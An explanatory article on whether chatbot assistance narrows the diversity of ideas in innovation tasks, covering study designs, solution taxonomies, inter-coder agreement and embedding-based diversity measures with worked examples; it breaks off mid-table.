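# Does chatbot assistance narrow the range of ideas people produce in innovation tasks?

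## What does it mean for ideas to become narrower?

Ideas become narrower when the diversity of an idea pool falls. The pool is all the ideas that one group of people, or one model, produces for the same task. When people use a chatbot, judges often prefer the ideas they produce, but different people's ideas may become more alike. Most papers call this homogenization. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) defines it as a reduced diversity of meanings across users, which can occur even while each user's creativity improves.

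### Two innovation tasks

An innovation task asks for a new way to meet some need. Unlike an arithmetic problem, it has many acceptable answers, so two people can both do well with ideas that have nothing in common.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) used a task from an MBA product design course, in which fifty students had to think up physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. The paper defines an idea as a novel match between a need and a solution. One student noticed that people like high heels for dressy occasions but struggle to walk far in them (the need), and proposed a shoe whose heel folds down or comes off (the solution). Two ideas can share a need and differ in the solution, or the other way round.

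The second task is about strategy. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) asked 1,053 first-year undergraduates to act as consultants to the merchandise shop of Bocconi University in Milan. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system inside a chatbot.) The shop sells items such as hoodies and T-shirts, mostly to current students and their families. The university's alumni, who number at least 144,000, buy only occasionally, at reunions or on campus visits. Each student wrote about 180 words on how to make alumni more aware of the merchandise and more likely to use it. The researchers counted nearly seven ideas in the average recommendation, whereas a product pitch contains one. Bocconi's own summary describes the exercise as a standard one in marketing and particularly well suited to a language model.

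### Quality, novelty and diversity

Quality is how good a single idea is on a stated criterion. For the student products, Terwiesch and colleagues asked college-age Americans how likely they would be to buy each one. For the merchandise task, trained master's students scored each recommendation from 1 to 5 on how well it would raise awareness and usage.

Novelty is how unusual a single idea is compared with some reference. Terwiesch and colleagues had raters judge each product "relative to other products you have seen". Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, instead counted the ideas that no other participant proposed. These measures can give different results. If twenty students independently propose the folding heel, a shopper who has never seen one will find it novel, even though it is common among the students'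 ideas.

Diversity is how much the ideas in a pool differ from one another. Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate this with an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. The holder and the riser are similar because both are stands that make reading more comfortable, while the strap solves a different problem. A pool with one stand and the strap is therefore more diverse than a pool with both stands, regardless of how good the products are. A diverse pool can also consist entirely of familiar things, such as an umbrella, a kettle and a bicycle lock. Researchers measure diversity by sorting ideas into solution categories (classes of ideas that solve the problem in the same basic way) or by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts according to their meaning.

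The word "creativity" tends to blur the difference between the quality of individual ideas and the variety among them. Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024) reports an experiment on short stories in which creativity means novelty and usefulness. Readers rated both one story at a time, so the ratings could all rise whether or not the stories had grown more alike.

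In an invented example, four students each propose one product, first alone and then with a chatbot, and a panel scores every idea out of ten.

| Student | Idea alone | Score | Idea with a chatbot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Shower caddy that drains itself | 4 | Desk lamp with a phone charger | 7 |
| Ben | Lockable box for a shared fridge | 5 | Desk organizer with charging ports | 7 |
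| Chloe | Folding rack for drying clothes | 3 | Bedside shelf with a wireless charger | 6 |
| Dev | Earplugs on a neck cord | 4 | Laptop stand with a charging hub | 6 |

Every score goes up, but the pool shrinks from four quite different problems (wet toiletries, stolen food, laundry, noise) to one, which is finding somewhere to charge a phone or laptop. Any of the four students, looking only at their own two ideas, would correctly conclude that the chatbot had helped. The loss of variety is visible only when someone compares ideas across students. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, in which writers are individually better off but together produce a narrower range of work. How much the loss matters depends on what the pool is for. A firm that wants to invest in many different ideas needs variety more than a student who wants one good product.

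### Variety within a person and between people

When people offer several ideas each, those ideas can vary in two ways. Within-person diversity is how much the ideas from one participant or chatbot session differ from one another. Between-person diversity is how much the ideas from different participants or sessions differ. Suppose the same four students do the Bocconi task and offer three ideas each.

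| Student | Three ideas alone | Three ideas with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Reunion stall; reunion discount; reunion T-shirt | Reunion stall; free shipping abroad; leather briefcase |
| Ben | Free shipping abroad; faster online checkout; online gift wrapping | Reunion discount; faster online checkout; fountain pen |
| Chloe | Leather briefcase; fountain pen; silk tie | Reunion T-shirt; online gift wrapping; silk tie |
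| Dev | Alumni ambassadors; reward for referring a friend; posts by well-known graduates | Reunion stall; free shipping abroad; fountain pen |

Working alone, each student sticks to one theme: Ana to reunions, Ben to the online shop, Chloe to products for the office, Dev to word of mouth. Within-person diversity is low and between-person diversity is high. With the chatbot, every list contains one reunion idea, one online-shop idea and one office product. Each person's list has become more varied, but anyone who has read Ana's can make a fair guess at Ben's. The pool loses only one of its four themes, word of mouth, so counting themes would show a mild change and miss most of what happened. Swapping the two columns gives the opposite case, a tool that pushes each user deeper into a separate speciality.

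Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, attribute between-person diversity to differences in what people know. Asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows migration seasons, while a sedentary software engineer might think of an app that turns workouts into a game. They attribute limits on within-person diversity to fixation, the tendency of a person's later ideas to stay close to the early ones.

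Anderson and colleagues also point out that participants can see only their own ideas. They can keep adding to their list until it seems varied enough, but they cannot notice or correct a fall in between-person diversity.

Published measures do not always match these definitions exactly. Asirvatham and colleagues measure what they call between-solution diversity by comparing each student's ideas with those of the other 1,052 students in the experiment, including students in other groups. An assisted student's score is therefore a distance from the full sample, which is arguably closer to novelty relative to that sample than to diversity within the assisted group.

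### How a chatbot produces text

Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "a useful gadget for a dorm room is a portable", the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, with a high one for "charger", a lower one for "blender" and a tiny one for "trombone". The chatbot picks one continuation at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Developers also train the model on people's judgements about which answers are better, which makes the kinds of answers people tend to prefer more likely.

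Because the draw is random, two users who type the same request will seldom get the same wording. But both responses are drawn from the same probabilities, so the likely ideas will tend to appear in both. Lennart Meincke, a researcher on the student-product study, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, that fewer distinct ideas are unsurprising "because they all come from the same underlying distribution".

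Deng and colleagues describe human knowledge as divided among individuals, each with a small, idiosyncratic sample of it, whereas training a chatbot merges the writing of millions of people into one set of probabilities. Asking a hundred people for an idea therefore draws on a hundred different samples, while opening a hundred new chats draws on the same set of probabilities each time.

Users can make varied suggestions more likely by asking for different things, but they may not do so. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, 31 of 36 participants pasted the wording of the task straight into ChatGPT, but only one of them handed in a complete ChatGPT answer without selecting or editing. Because people choose among suggestions, rewrite them and add their own, similar suggestions need not lead to similar ideas. Only an experiment with human participants can show whether they do.

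### Three study designs

Much of the confusion about this question comes from lumping together experiments that put the chatbot in different places.

In a free-chat study, participants use the chatbot as they please while doing the task, and researchers compare them with people who could not use it. The Bocconi experiment, which made ChatGPT available in a separate browser tab, is one example. Another is the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, who gave people eight minutes at a time for questions such as how to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with. Their participants also answered some of the questions with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice like "Turn it upside down". Their experiment therefore compares ChatGPT with another aid, while the Bocconi experiment compares it with no aid.

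In other experiments, people see a few AI-written ideas but cannot converse with the AI. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest got none. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024), participants saw AI-written ideas or strategies in the early rounds and then worked without help in a test round. This design lets researchers control what people see, but everyone who received the list of ideas in the second experiment had access to the same ideas, so some resemblance among their answers was to be expected from the set-up alone. However, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), a large experiment on passive exposure, found that seeing AI ideas increased collective diversity.

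In model-only studies, researchers compare ideas from people with ideas taken directly from a model, which no participant has chosen or edited. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas from their 2021 students with 200 from GPT-4, which wrote half of its ideas after seeing six successful ones from earlier classes. Deng and colleagues compared 99 people with 99 separate chatbot sessions, with each person and each session producing ten ideas for fitness products. Such studies are good evidence about what models suggest, but they provide no evidence about what a person would have done with the suggestions.

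One experiment can include several of these arrangements. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had some people write metaphors unaided, gave others AI-written metaphors to work from, and let others invent their own metaphor and use AI only to polish the explanation. They then had models imitate the whole set of writers, with no human involved. "Writing with AI" describes both assisted conditions, but the AI can supply the idea only in the first.

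Of the three designs, only free chat directly tests whether chatbot assistance narrows people's ideas, and only if the comparison group is fair. It includes everything assistance involves in practice, including the user's freedom to ask an odd question or ignore the reply. Showing people AI-written ideas tests only the effect of reading them. Model-only comparisons help explain why narrowing might happen, but people could still produce varied ideas with a model whose own ideas are all alike.

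Reviews that pool many studies make this distinction differently. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, separate the question of whether AI can generate creative ideas from the question of how far it can help people generate them. According to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026), the review by de Rooij and Biskjaer included only experiments that compared people working with AI against people working alone. That rule excludes model-only comparisons, but it still allows results from free chat and from a handful of AI-written prompts to be averaged together.

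## How are ideas sorted into solution categories?

To tell whether a pool of ideas has narrowed, researchers need a rule for when two ideas count as the same. A folding drying rack and a retractable clothesline are different objects, but both give a student somewhere to hang wet clothes. Researchers settle such cases with a taxonomy, which is a full set of solution categories and the rules for assigning ideas to them.

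### Uses for a brick

This way of scoring ideas comes from the Alternative Uses Task, a psychological test associated with the American psychologist J. P. Guilford. People list as many uses as they can for a common object such as a brick. One score, flexibility, is the number of categories a person's answers cover. In an example from *Putting GPT-3's Creativity to the (Alternative Uses) Test* (2022), one person suggests using the brick as a paperweight, a doorstop and a bookend. These three answers count as one category because they all hold something in place. Another person suggests a paperweight, sidewalk chalk and a hot water bottle, which count as three categories.

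Flexibility is the number of categories in one person's list, so it measures within-person diversity. Counting the categories across everyone's answers measures the diversity of the whole pool. Both counts tend to rise with the number of answers, so *Individual differences and creative ideation* adjusts each participant's flexibility score for how many answers they gave.

The right categories are less obvious than the brick example suggests. In *Acute effects of different resistance training intensities on creative thinking*, the raters put "build a wall" and "build a house" under construction, but they put "paperweight" under weight and "doorstop" under stopper. Under their scheme, the first person's list would cover at least two categories instead of one.

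### A tree for engineering designs

Flexibility scores count all differences between categories as equally large. This is awkward in engineering, where two machines may work in completely different ways or differ only in the width of a pipe. *Metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness* (Shah, Vargas-Hernandez and Smith, 2003) addresses this by placing designs on a four-level tree.

One example from Shah and colleagues is a student competition to build a device that collects golf balls from a field. The top level of the tree is the physical principle, so a device that scoops up balls would be on a different branch from one that sucks them up. Two suction devices could differ in working principle, if one used a fan and the other a bellows. Two fan devices could differ in embodiment, which is roughly how the parts are shaped and arranged. The lowest level is detail, such as the width of the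 nozzle. Each branch scores 10 points at the top level, 6 at the second, 3 at the third and 1 at the lowest. A level with only one branch scores zero, because the ideas do not differ there.

The variety score of a set of ideas is

V = Σⱼ fⱼ (Σₖ Sₖ bⱼₖ) / n

where n is the number of ideas, Sₖ is the number of points for a branch at level k, and bⱼₖ is the number of branches at that level for function j. A golf-ball device has two functions, collecting balls and moving around, so each function gets its own tree and a weight fⱼ for its importance. In a simpler case with one function and eleven ideas, Shah and colleagues counted two branches at the top level, then five, six and four. The score is (2×10 + 5×6 + 6×3 + 4×1) / 11 = 72/11, or about 6.5.

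Two students each proposed six devices for collecting golf balls. The first student's devices all had some kind of shovel and ran on wheels, and the set scored 2.6. The second student's devices used four physical principles for collecting balls and two for moving around, and the set scored 8.7.

Adding an idea can lower the score under this formula. If the second student added a seventh device that was a copy of one of the six, the score would fall from 8.7 to 7.5, even though no idea had been lost. Researchers should therefore compare scores only between pools of the same size. Ahmed, Ramachandran and colleagues, in *Design Variety Measurement using Sharma-Mittal Entropy*, list further problems that researchers have found. The metric counts the same idea again at each level of the tree, and the choice of points has little empirical justification. In their own data, about 30% of the sets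 they drew at random had tied scores. Nelson, Wilson and colleagues, in *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, proposed a replacement that counts the points where ideas diverge and uses weights of 10, 5, 2 and 1, but Ahmed and colleagues found a similar share of ties with that version.

A summary of *Axiom-based aggregation functions for calculating variety, novelty, quality and quantity* raises a more basic objection, that researchers have no clear method for deciding when two ideas are different. The tree specifies how much a difference counts once someone has decided that it exists. The taxonomy is meant to make that decision consistent.

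### Building a taxonomy

The first step is to split answers into single ideas. Suppose a student in the Bocconi merchandise task writes: "Run a stall at reunions and send alumni a discount code, so that those living abroad can order later." This contains two ideas, the stall and the code, plus a reason for the second. To count as an idea, a recommendation had to be specific enough to stand alone as a proposal to management. "Improve marketing" was too vague, and supporting details and examples did not count separately. The researchers used a language model to extract the ideas from each answer sixteen times, with stricter and looser instructions, and kept any idea that appeared in at least two extractions. This lenient threshold probably raises the number of ideas, but the researchers applied it to all groups alike.

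Next, someone reads the ideas and gives each a short descriptive label, such as "reunion stall", "reunion discount" or "free shipping abroad". This usually produces too many labels, so the researchers merge those that describe the same basic solution. They then write a definition for each category and a rule for borderline cases. A discount that alumni can use only at a reunion could count as a price cut or as a reunion activity, and two coders may classify it differently without a rule for which feature takes priority. Trying the rules on a small batch of ideas exposes many of these problems. In *Acute effects of different resistance training intensities on creative thinking*, the raters drafted their categories from pilot data and then adjusted them over several rounds.

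Coders should not know which group an idea came from, because a coder who expects chatbot users to think alike may be quicker to put two of their ideas in the same category. The five raters in the weight-training study did not know the experimental condition. *Individual differences and creative ideation* hid participants' identities and sorted the answers alphabetically, which also broke up each person's list. Hiding the group is harder when one group has used a chatbot, because coders may recognize the chatbot's style. Rewriting every idea as a short, plain statement before coding would help.

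At least two coders then sort the same ideas independently. The percentage on which they agree makes their work look better than it is, since even people who guess will sometimes agree. Suppose two coders each label 80 of 100 ideas "online shop" and the other 20 "reunions". If they had handed out those labels at random, they would both choose "online shop" for about 64 ideas and "reunions" for about 4, and so agree on 68% of ideas without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

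κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of ideas on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two coders agree on 84 of the 100 ideas and would be expected to agree on 68 by chance, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, or halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

In *Placebo can enhance creativity*, two raters grouped similar uses for household items and agreed 89.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. In *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements*, two coders sorted uses for a brick, a newspaper and a shoe, with kappas from 0.76 to 0.85. These values show that the coders applied the rules consistently, but not that the categories are good, since two people who sorted ideas by word count would also agree perfectly.

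### Where the categories come from

Some researchers fix the categories before they see any answers, as in *Effects of transcranial direct current stimulation*, where each object had its own set. This prevents them from adjusting the categories to get the result they want, and it lets different studies use the same ones. The drawback is that people have ideas nobody anticipated, which may not fit any of the categories.

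In another contest that Shah and colleagues analyzed, students had to build a device that would travel as far as possible on a fixed volume of compressed air. To score the novelty of the 46 entries, the researchers first used a predefined scale with three kinds of propulsion: jet, turbine and "other". The "other" category included paddlewheels, hovercraft and a catapult. The catapult went 200 feet, and no other device went farther than 26. When the researchers instead listed the kinds of propulsion the students had used, they found ten.

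The two scales produced very similar novelty scores (correlation 0.94). A large "other" category would be a serious problem for measuring diversity, though, because it would count a paddlewheel, a hovercraft and a catapult as three versions of one solution. If people without a chatbot have more of these unusual ideas, the category will hide some of their variety and make any narrowing in the assisted group look smaller than it is.

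Drawing the categories from the data avoids this, since every idea helps to shape the taxonomy. However, the result depends on whose ideas the researchers start from. If most of them come from chatbot users, the taxonomy may split the topics common in that group into many narrow categories and put other topics into a few broad ones. A simple precaution is to mix equal numbers of ideas from each group before drafting the labels.

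A third option is to ask experts to solve the problem and turn their solutions into categories. The Bocconi researchers interviewed a marketing professor, the manager of the merchandise shop and an expert alumnus. They could have turned these experts' recommendations into categories, but they compared whole texts instead. Expert categories can show whether beginners reach the solutions that professionals would recommend, but they measure diversity poorly because any idea that no expert mentioned has no category.

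### A taxonomy with 28 categories

Deng and colleagues drew their taxonomy for fitness products from the data. It has three dimensions, and every product gets exactly one category on each. They preferred categories to embeddings because they thought embeddings were too sensitive to wording.

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Industry context (9) | Strength & Muscle; Cardio & Endurance; Mobility & Flexibility; Body Composition; Recovery & Injury; Balance & Coordination; Mental Wellbeing; General Wellness; None/Utility Only |
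| Psychological need (9) | Progress & Mastery; Personalization; Motivation & Discipline; Fun & Engagement; Social & Belonging; Convenience & Access; Self-Expression & Identity; Novelty & Curiosity; None/Functional Only |
| Product form (10) | Wearable; App / Software; Smart Equipment; Immersive Tech; Traditional Equipment; Apparel & Accessories; Consumables; Integrated Furniture; Subscription / Coaching; Outdoor / Environmental |

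The language model Claude first described each idea in its own words, which produced 49 labels for industry context, 106 for psychological need and 37 for product form. Claude then condensed the labels for each of these three dimensions into seven themes. The researchers reviewed the 21 themes and changed many. They separated balance from flexibility because a balance board and a stretching aid serve different training goals. They merged "guidance" with "progress tracking" because a product that corrects a user's form fitted both definitions. They removed "nutrition and hydration" from the health goals because it described what a product is rather than what it is for, so a protein drink was classified as a consumable. They also dropped a fourth dimension, core function, because it repeated the psychological need.

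There is no "other" category. The two "none" categories are for products with no clear health effect or no psychological appeal beyond their function. Another language model, GPT-4o, then assigned every idea to the final categories.

One participant proposed a portable dumbbell set for people who want to keep training on vacation. The idea falls under Strength & Muscle for industry context, Convenience & Access for psychological need, and Traditional Equipment for product form. The table below adds three invented ideas.

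| Idea | Industry context | Psychological need | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable dumbbell set | Strength & Muscle | Convenience & Access | Traditional Equipment |
| Dumbbell that records each lift and charts progress | Strength & Muscle | Progress & Mastery | Smart Equipment |
| App that turns a run into a zombie chase | Cardio & Endurance | Fun & Engagement | App / Software |
| Resistance bands that fit in a coat pocket | Strength & Muscle | Convenience & Access | Traditional Equipment |

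Deng and colleagues calculate three metrics from codes like these. The first is the number of different categories that appear in the pool, with a maximum of 28 (9 + 9 + 10). The first three ideas in the table cover eight categories (two contexts, three needs and three forms). The second is the number of different combinations of context, need and form, with a maximum of 810 (9 × 9 × 10). The first three ideas have three combinations.

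The third metric is the average number of dimensions on which two ideas differ, with a maximum of 3. The two dumbbells differ in need and form, so their distance is 2. The running app differs from each dumbbell on all three dimensions, so the average over the three pairs is (2 + 3 + 3) / 3, or about 2.7.

The resistance bands have the same three codes as the portable dumbbells, so adding them leaves the pool at eight categories and three combinations. The average distance falls to about 2.2 because one of the six pairs now has a distance of zero. Adding an idea can lower the average distance but never the number of categories or combinations, so a larger pool has an advantage on those two metrics.

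Deng and colleagues also use the taxonomy to measure between-person and within-person diversity separately. For between-person diversity, they calculate the metrics using only each participant's first idea, before that person could get stuck on a theme. For within-person diversity, they record how quickly new categories appear across each participant's ten ideas. Each idea can add at most three categories. Someone who moves from a running app to a yoga mat to a protein drink will gain categories faster than someone who proposes ten kinds of dumbbell.

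### Counting how evenly ideas are spread

A set of ideas can cover many categories and still consist mostly of one kind of idea. Suppose two groups each produce ten ideas across the same five categories. The first group has two ideas in each category, while the second has six in one category and one in each of the others. Both groups score 5 on a count of categories, although more than half of the second group's ideas are the same kind of solution.

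The effective number of categories takes this into account:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

The share of ideas in a category is p, and the sum covers every category that contains an idea. The quantity inside the parentheses is the pool's entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the category of an idea picked at random. Its exponential is the effective number of categories, meaning the number of equally full categories that would give the same entropy. For the first group, every p is 0.2, the entropy is ln 5, and the effective number is exactly 5. For the second, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 4 × 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.23, so the effective number is about 3.4.

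Economists use a related measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to describe how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares, and higher values mean more concentration. The first group scores 0.2 and the second 0.4. Ahmed and colleagues adapted this index to engineering designs. On two new datasets, it was better than the tree-based metrics at matching people's judgements of which set was more varied, and it did not require building a tree. The average distance used by Deng and colleagues also reflects how evenly ideas are spread. On a single dimension, it is the chance that two ideas from the pool belong to different categories, which is 89% for the first group and 67% for the second.

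The evenness of ideas across categories is likely to matter a good deal in studies of chatbots. If an assistant keeps suggesting the same popular solution, some users will still propose others, and a few such ideas are enough to keep every category occupied. The mix of solutions can therefore change considerably before any category disappears.

### How fine should the categories be?

How finely to divide the ideas may be the most important choice in a taxonomy. Suppose six students propose products for a dorm room without a chatbot, and six others do so with one.

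- **Without a chatbot:** white-noise machine, ultraviolet toothbrush cleaner, alarm that shakes the mattress, folding drying rack, lockable food box, step stool.
- **With a chatbot:** wireless charging pad, lamp with a charging port, bedside shelf with a charger, cable clips, pen tray, drawer divider.

The effective number of categories depends entirely on how the researchers sort these.

| How the researchers sort the ideas | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
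|---|---|---|
| Electrical or not | 2 | 2 |
| Problem the product solves | 6 | 2 |
| Exact product | 6 | 6 |

The pools look equally diverse with coarse categories, because each has three electrical products and three others, and with very fine categories, because no product appears twice. Only the middle row shows that all the chatbot users' ideas were for charging devices or tidying desks. A study could count accurately using the categories in the first or last row and still wrongly conclude that the ideas had not narrowed.

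The same thing can happen with real data. Deng and colleagues compared 990 ideas from people with 990 from GPT-4o. The people's ideas covered all 28 categories and the model's covered 23, but the people produced 208 combinations and the model only 89. Almost any pool of nearly a thousand ideas will touch most of 28 broad categories, so the number of categories covered will usually differ little between pools.

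The right level of detail depends on how the ideas will be used. A company deciding which markets to enter may care only whether ideas serve different needs, while an engineer choosing a mechanism needs to know whether they work differently. It makes sense for researchers to choose the main level before seeing the results, based on which differences matter to the people who will use the ideas, and to report a coarser and a finer level as well. If narrowing appears at all three levels, the choice of categories is unlikely to explain it. If it appears at only one, readers can judge whether they care about that level.

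### Proposals that fit several categories

Many ideas fit more than one category. *Characterising the Creative Process in Humans and Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of throwing a brick to produce a sound, which is both a way of throwing and a way of making noise. The study gave each answer only one category, which the researchers acknowledged as a limitation. In *FlexMind* (Yang, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a brainstorming tool sorts 50 ideas for washing clothes with less water into 10 categories, such as chemical treatment and energy-based decontamination. One idea, a lemon spray, can count as a natural ingredient or as a method of cleaning only the dirty patch, depending on which feature interests the user.

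Separate dimensions solve part of the problem. Under the fitness taxonomy, the portable dumbbells get one code for strength and another for convenience, so nobody has to choose between them. But a product that improves both strength and balance still has to go under one or the other.

Longer proposals are harder to sort, because assigning a whole Bocconi recommendation to one category would discard most of its ideas. Researchers can keep all the ideas by allowing several categories per proposal or splitting it into single ideas, but then a student with twelve ideas has four times as much influence on the solution mix as a student with three. If chatbot users write longer lists, their pool may cover more categories for that reason alone. One remedy is to give each participant a total weight of one, so that each idea from a student with four counts as a quarter. Researchers can also report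 the share of participants who mention each category at least once, which is easy to interpret, although longer lists still raise it.

Splitting a proposal into parts also discards how the parts fit together. Two students might both suggest a reunion stall, a discount code and alumni ambassadors, but one wants the ambassadors to run the stall and hand out the codes, while the other proposes three unrelated campaigns. A coder who splits the proposals would record the same three ideas for both students.

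### Language models as coders

Sorting thousands of ideas by hand is slow, and researchers have long tried to automate it. In *Scoring Divergent Thinking Tests by Computer With a Semantics-Based Algorithm*, Beketayev and Runco (2016) tested a program that compared people's answers with networks of related concepts. Its scores for 250 people correlated at 0.74 with conventional flexibility scores. A language model is closer to a human coder than that program was, because it can follow written category definitions.

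Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o both to generate ideas and to categorize them, so the model might have treated its own ideas differently. To check, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash recode the ideas using the same taxonomy. The two models agreed on 76.9% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.70. Agreement was highest for product form (0.75) and lowest for psychological need (0.64), which is plausible because a product's form is easier to identify than the need it serves.

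When Gemini replaced GPT-4o as the coder, the number of combinations found rose from 208 to 224 for the human ideas and from 89 to 90 for GPT-4o's own ideas. This slightly widened the gap between people and the model, whereas correcting a bias in the original comparison would be expected to narrow it. The researchers also generated ideas with two other models, and the order of the conditions remained almost the same. In some of these runs, they excluded a few ideas that a coder had failed to label validly, at most 34 of 990 in any condition.

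These checks make it unlikely that the findings depend on a quirk of GPT-4o. They are weaker evidence that people would sort the ideas the same way, because two language models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. Both might categorize a clumsily worded human idea by its most prominent word instead of its meaning. The most direct test is to have people code random samples of assisted and unassisted ideas, then calculate their agreement with the model (kappa) separately for each group. If agreement is much lower in one group, some of the measured difference in diversity may come from the coding.

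## How is similarity scored from the text of ideas?

Text-based measures score how similar two ideas are, whereas a taxonomy only records whether they share a category. A program converts each idea into an embedding and calculates how close the embeddings are, so nobody has to define categories first.

### Ideas as points

Terwiesch and colleagues embedded their product ideas with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a Google model that converts a text of any length into 512 numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar numbers. These numbers serve as coordinates, so each idea is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A single coordinate rarely has a meaning a person could name, so an idea's position relative to the others is what matters.

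For illustration, the researchers flattened this space into a two-dimensional map. The book holder and the laptop riser are next to each other on the map, and the water-bottle strap is far from both. Flattening distorts distances, so the researchers used the full 512 numbers for their calculations.

The usual score for two embeddings is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them. If embeddings had only two numbers, the formula for ideas a and b would be

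cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (√(a₁² + a₂²) × √(b₁² + b₂²))

Suppose the book holder is at (4, 3), the laptop riser at (3, 4) and the bottle strap at (−3, 4). Each point is 5 units from the origin, so the denominator is always 5 × 5 = 25. The holder and the riser score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The riser and the strap score (−9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28, and the holder and the strap score (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. The same method works with 512 numbers, but the sums are longer.

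A score of 1 means that two ideas' vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means that they are at right angles. Negative scores are possible but rare for real ideas. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, so the holder and the riser are 0.04 apart. Researchers can also compare an idea with a text outside the pool, such as an expert's recommendation, but this measures closeness to that text rather than diversity within the pool.

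### Four scores for a pool

The most common score for a whole pool of ideas is average pairwise similarity, the mean similarity over every possible pair. A lower score means a more diverse pool. For the three products, the score is (0.96 + 0.28 + 0) / 3, or about 0.41.

A second measure uses the pool's center, which is the average of its embeddings. Doshi and Hauser compared each idea with the average of all the others, then took the mean of those similarities. Ideas that lie far from the center indicate a diverse pool.

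The minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the ideas, and longer links mean more diversity. For the three products, it joins the holder to the riser (0.04) and the riser to the strap (0.72), and leaves out the longer link from the holder to the strap. The links total 0.76, an average of 0.38 each.

Researchers can also choose a similarity threshold, such as 0.80, and report the share of ideas that have no near-duplicate above it. Of the three products, only the strap has no near-duplicate, so the share is one third. In a variant of this method, Deng and colleagues counted ideas linked by such similarities as one concept and reported the percentage of unique concepts. The three products would count as two concepts.

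These measures can disagree sharply. For example, one pool might contain five copies of a phone charger and five copies of a laundry rack, with a similarity of 0 between the two products. Another might contain ten different desk accessories, with a similarity of 0.44 between every pair. If identical ideas score 1, both pools have an average pairwise similarity of about 0.44, although the first contains only two distinct ideas and the second contains ten.

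| Measure | Two products, five copies each | Ten related products |
|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Average similarity to the center | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average spanning tree link | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Ideas with no near-duplicate | 0% | 100% |

The first two measures do not show whether a pool of ideas contains two distinct products or ten. *Directed Diversity* (2021), a study of how to prompt crowds of people for varied ideas, warns that average pairwise distance is insensitive to tight clusters. The center measure has the same weakness because, in a large pool, it is close to the square root of average pairwise similarity. The two measures will therefore almost always agree, so their agreement adds little evidence.

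Something similar seems to have happened with real ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed 774 answers from Dutch students and 781 from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to the Alternative Uses Task. GPT-3's answers had only slightly higher average pairwise similarity than the students' (0.190 against 0.172) but a much shorter average tree link (0.230 against 0.371), probably because GPT-3 repeated itself closely while covering nearly the same range of uses.

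The spanning tree also has weaknesses. A tree for 200 ideas uses 199 links and ignores the other 19,701 pairs, so it reveals little about the pool's overall spread. One very odd idea can add a long link. As a pool grows, the total length tends to increase, while the average link tends to shrink because new ideas fill the gaps.

Near-duplicate counts depend heavily on the threshold and the size of the pool. With a threshold of 0.80, Deng and colleagues found 98.8% unique concepts among 990 human ideas and 47.8% among 990 from GPT-4o, a gap of 51 percentage points. In random pools of 100 ideas from the same data, the figures were 99.3% and 86.4%, a gap of only 13 points, because a smaller pool gives each idea fewer chances to have a near-duplicate. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that 6% of the AI-generated ideas were unique, compared with 100% in the human group,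 but this result also depends on the threshold and pool size. Near-duplicate counts also don't measure variation below the threshold, so ten different desk accessories get the same perfect score as ten unrelated products.

Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied how many topics each set contained, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, and how unrelated the topics were, then checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. They advise against average pairwise distance, which did worse than several alternatives. They recommend the spanning tree for detecting more topics or less related ones, but a different measure for evenness.

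Their results also changed with the embedding model. Average pairwise distance detected evenness poorly with one model and well with another. Pools of product ideas are far smaller than these sets, and a pitch is longer than a sentence, so the exact ranking of measures may not apply to product ideas. Results for product ideas probably also depend on the embedding model, which is a good reason to repeat an analysis with a second one.

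### Students against GPT-4

In their Study 2a, Terwiesch and colleagues measured the average pairwise similarity within three pools of ideas. It was 0.221 for the 200 student ideas, 0.414 for the 100 GPT-4 ideas written without examples of successful products, and 0.428 for the 100 written with them. GPT-4's ideas were more alike even though the researchers had shown it summaries of its earlier ideas and told it not to repeat them.

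They also calculated the center and spanning tree measures for the same ideas. The ranges below cover GPT-4's two pools.

| Measure | Students | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
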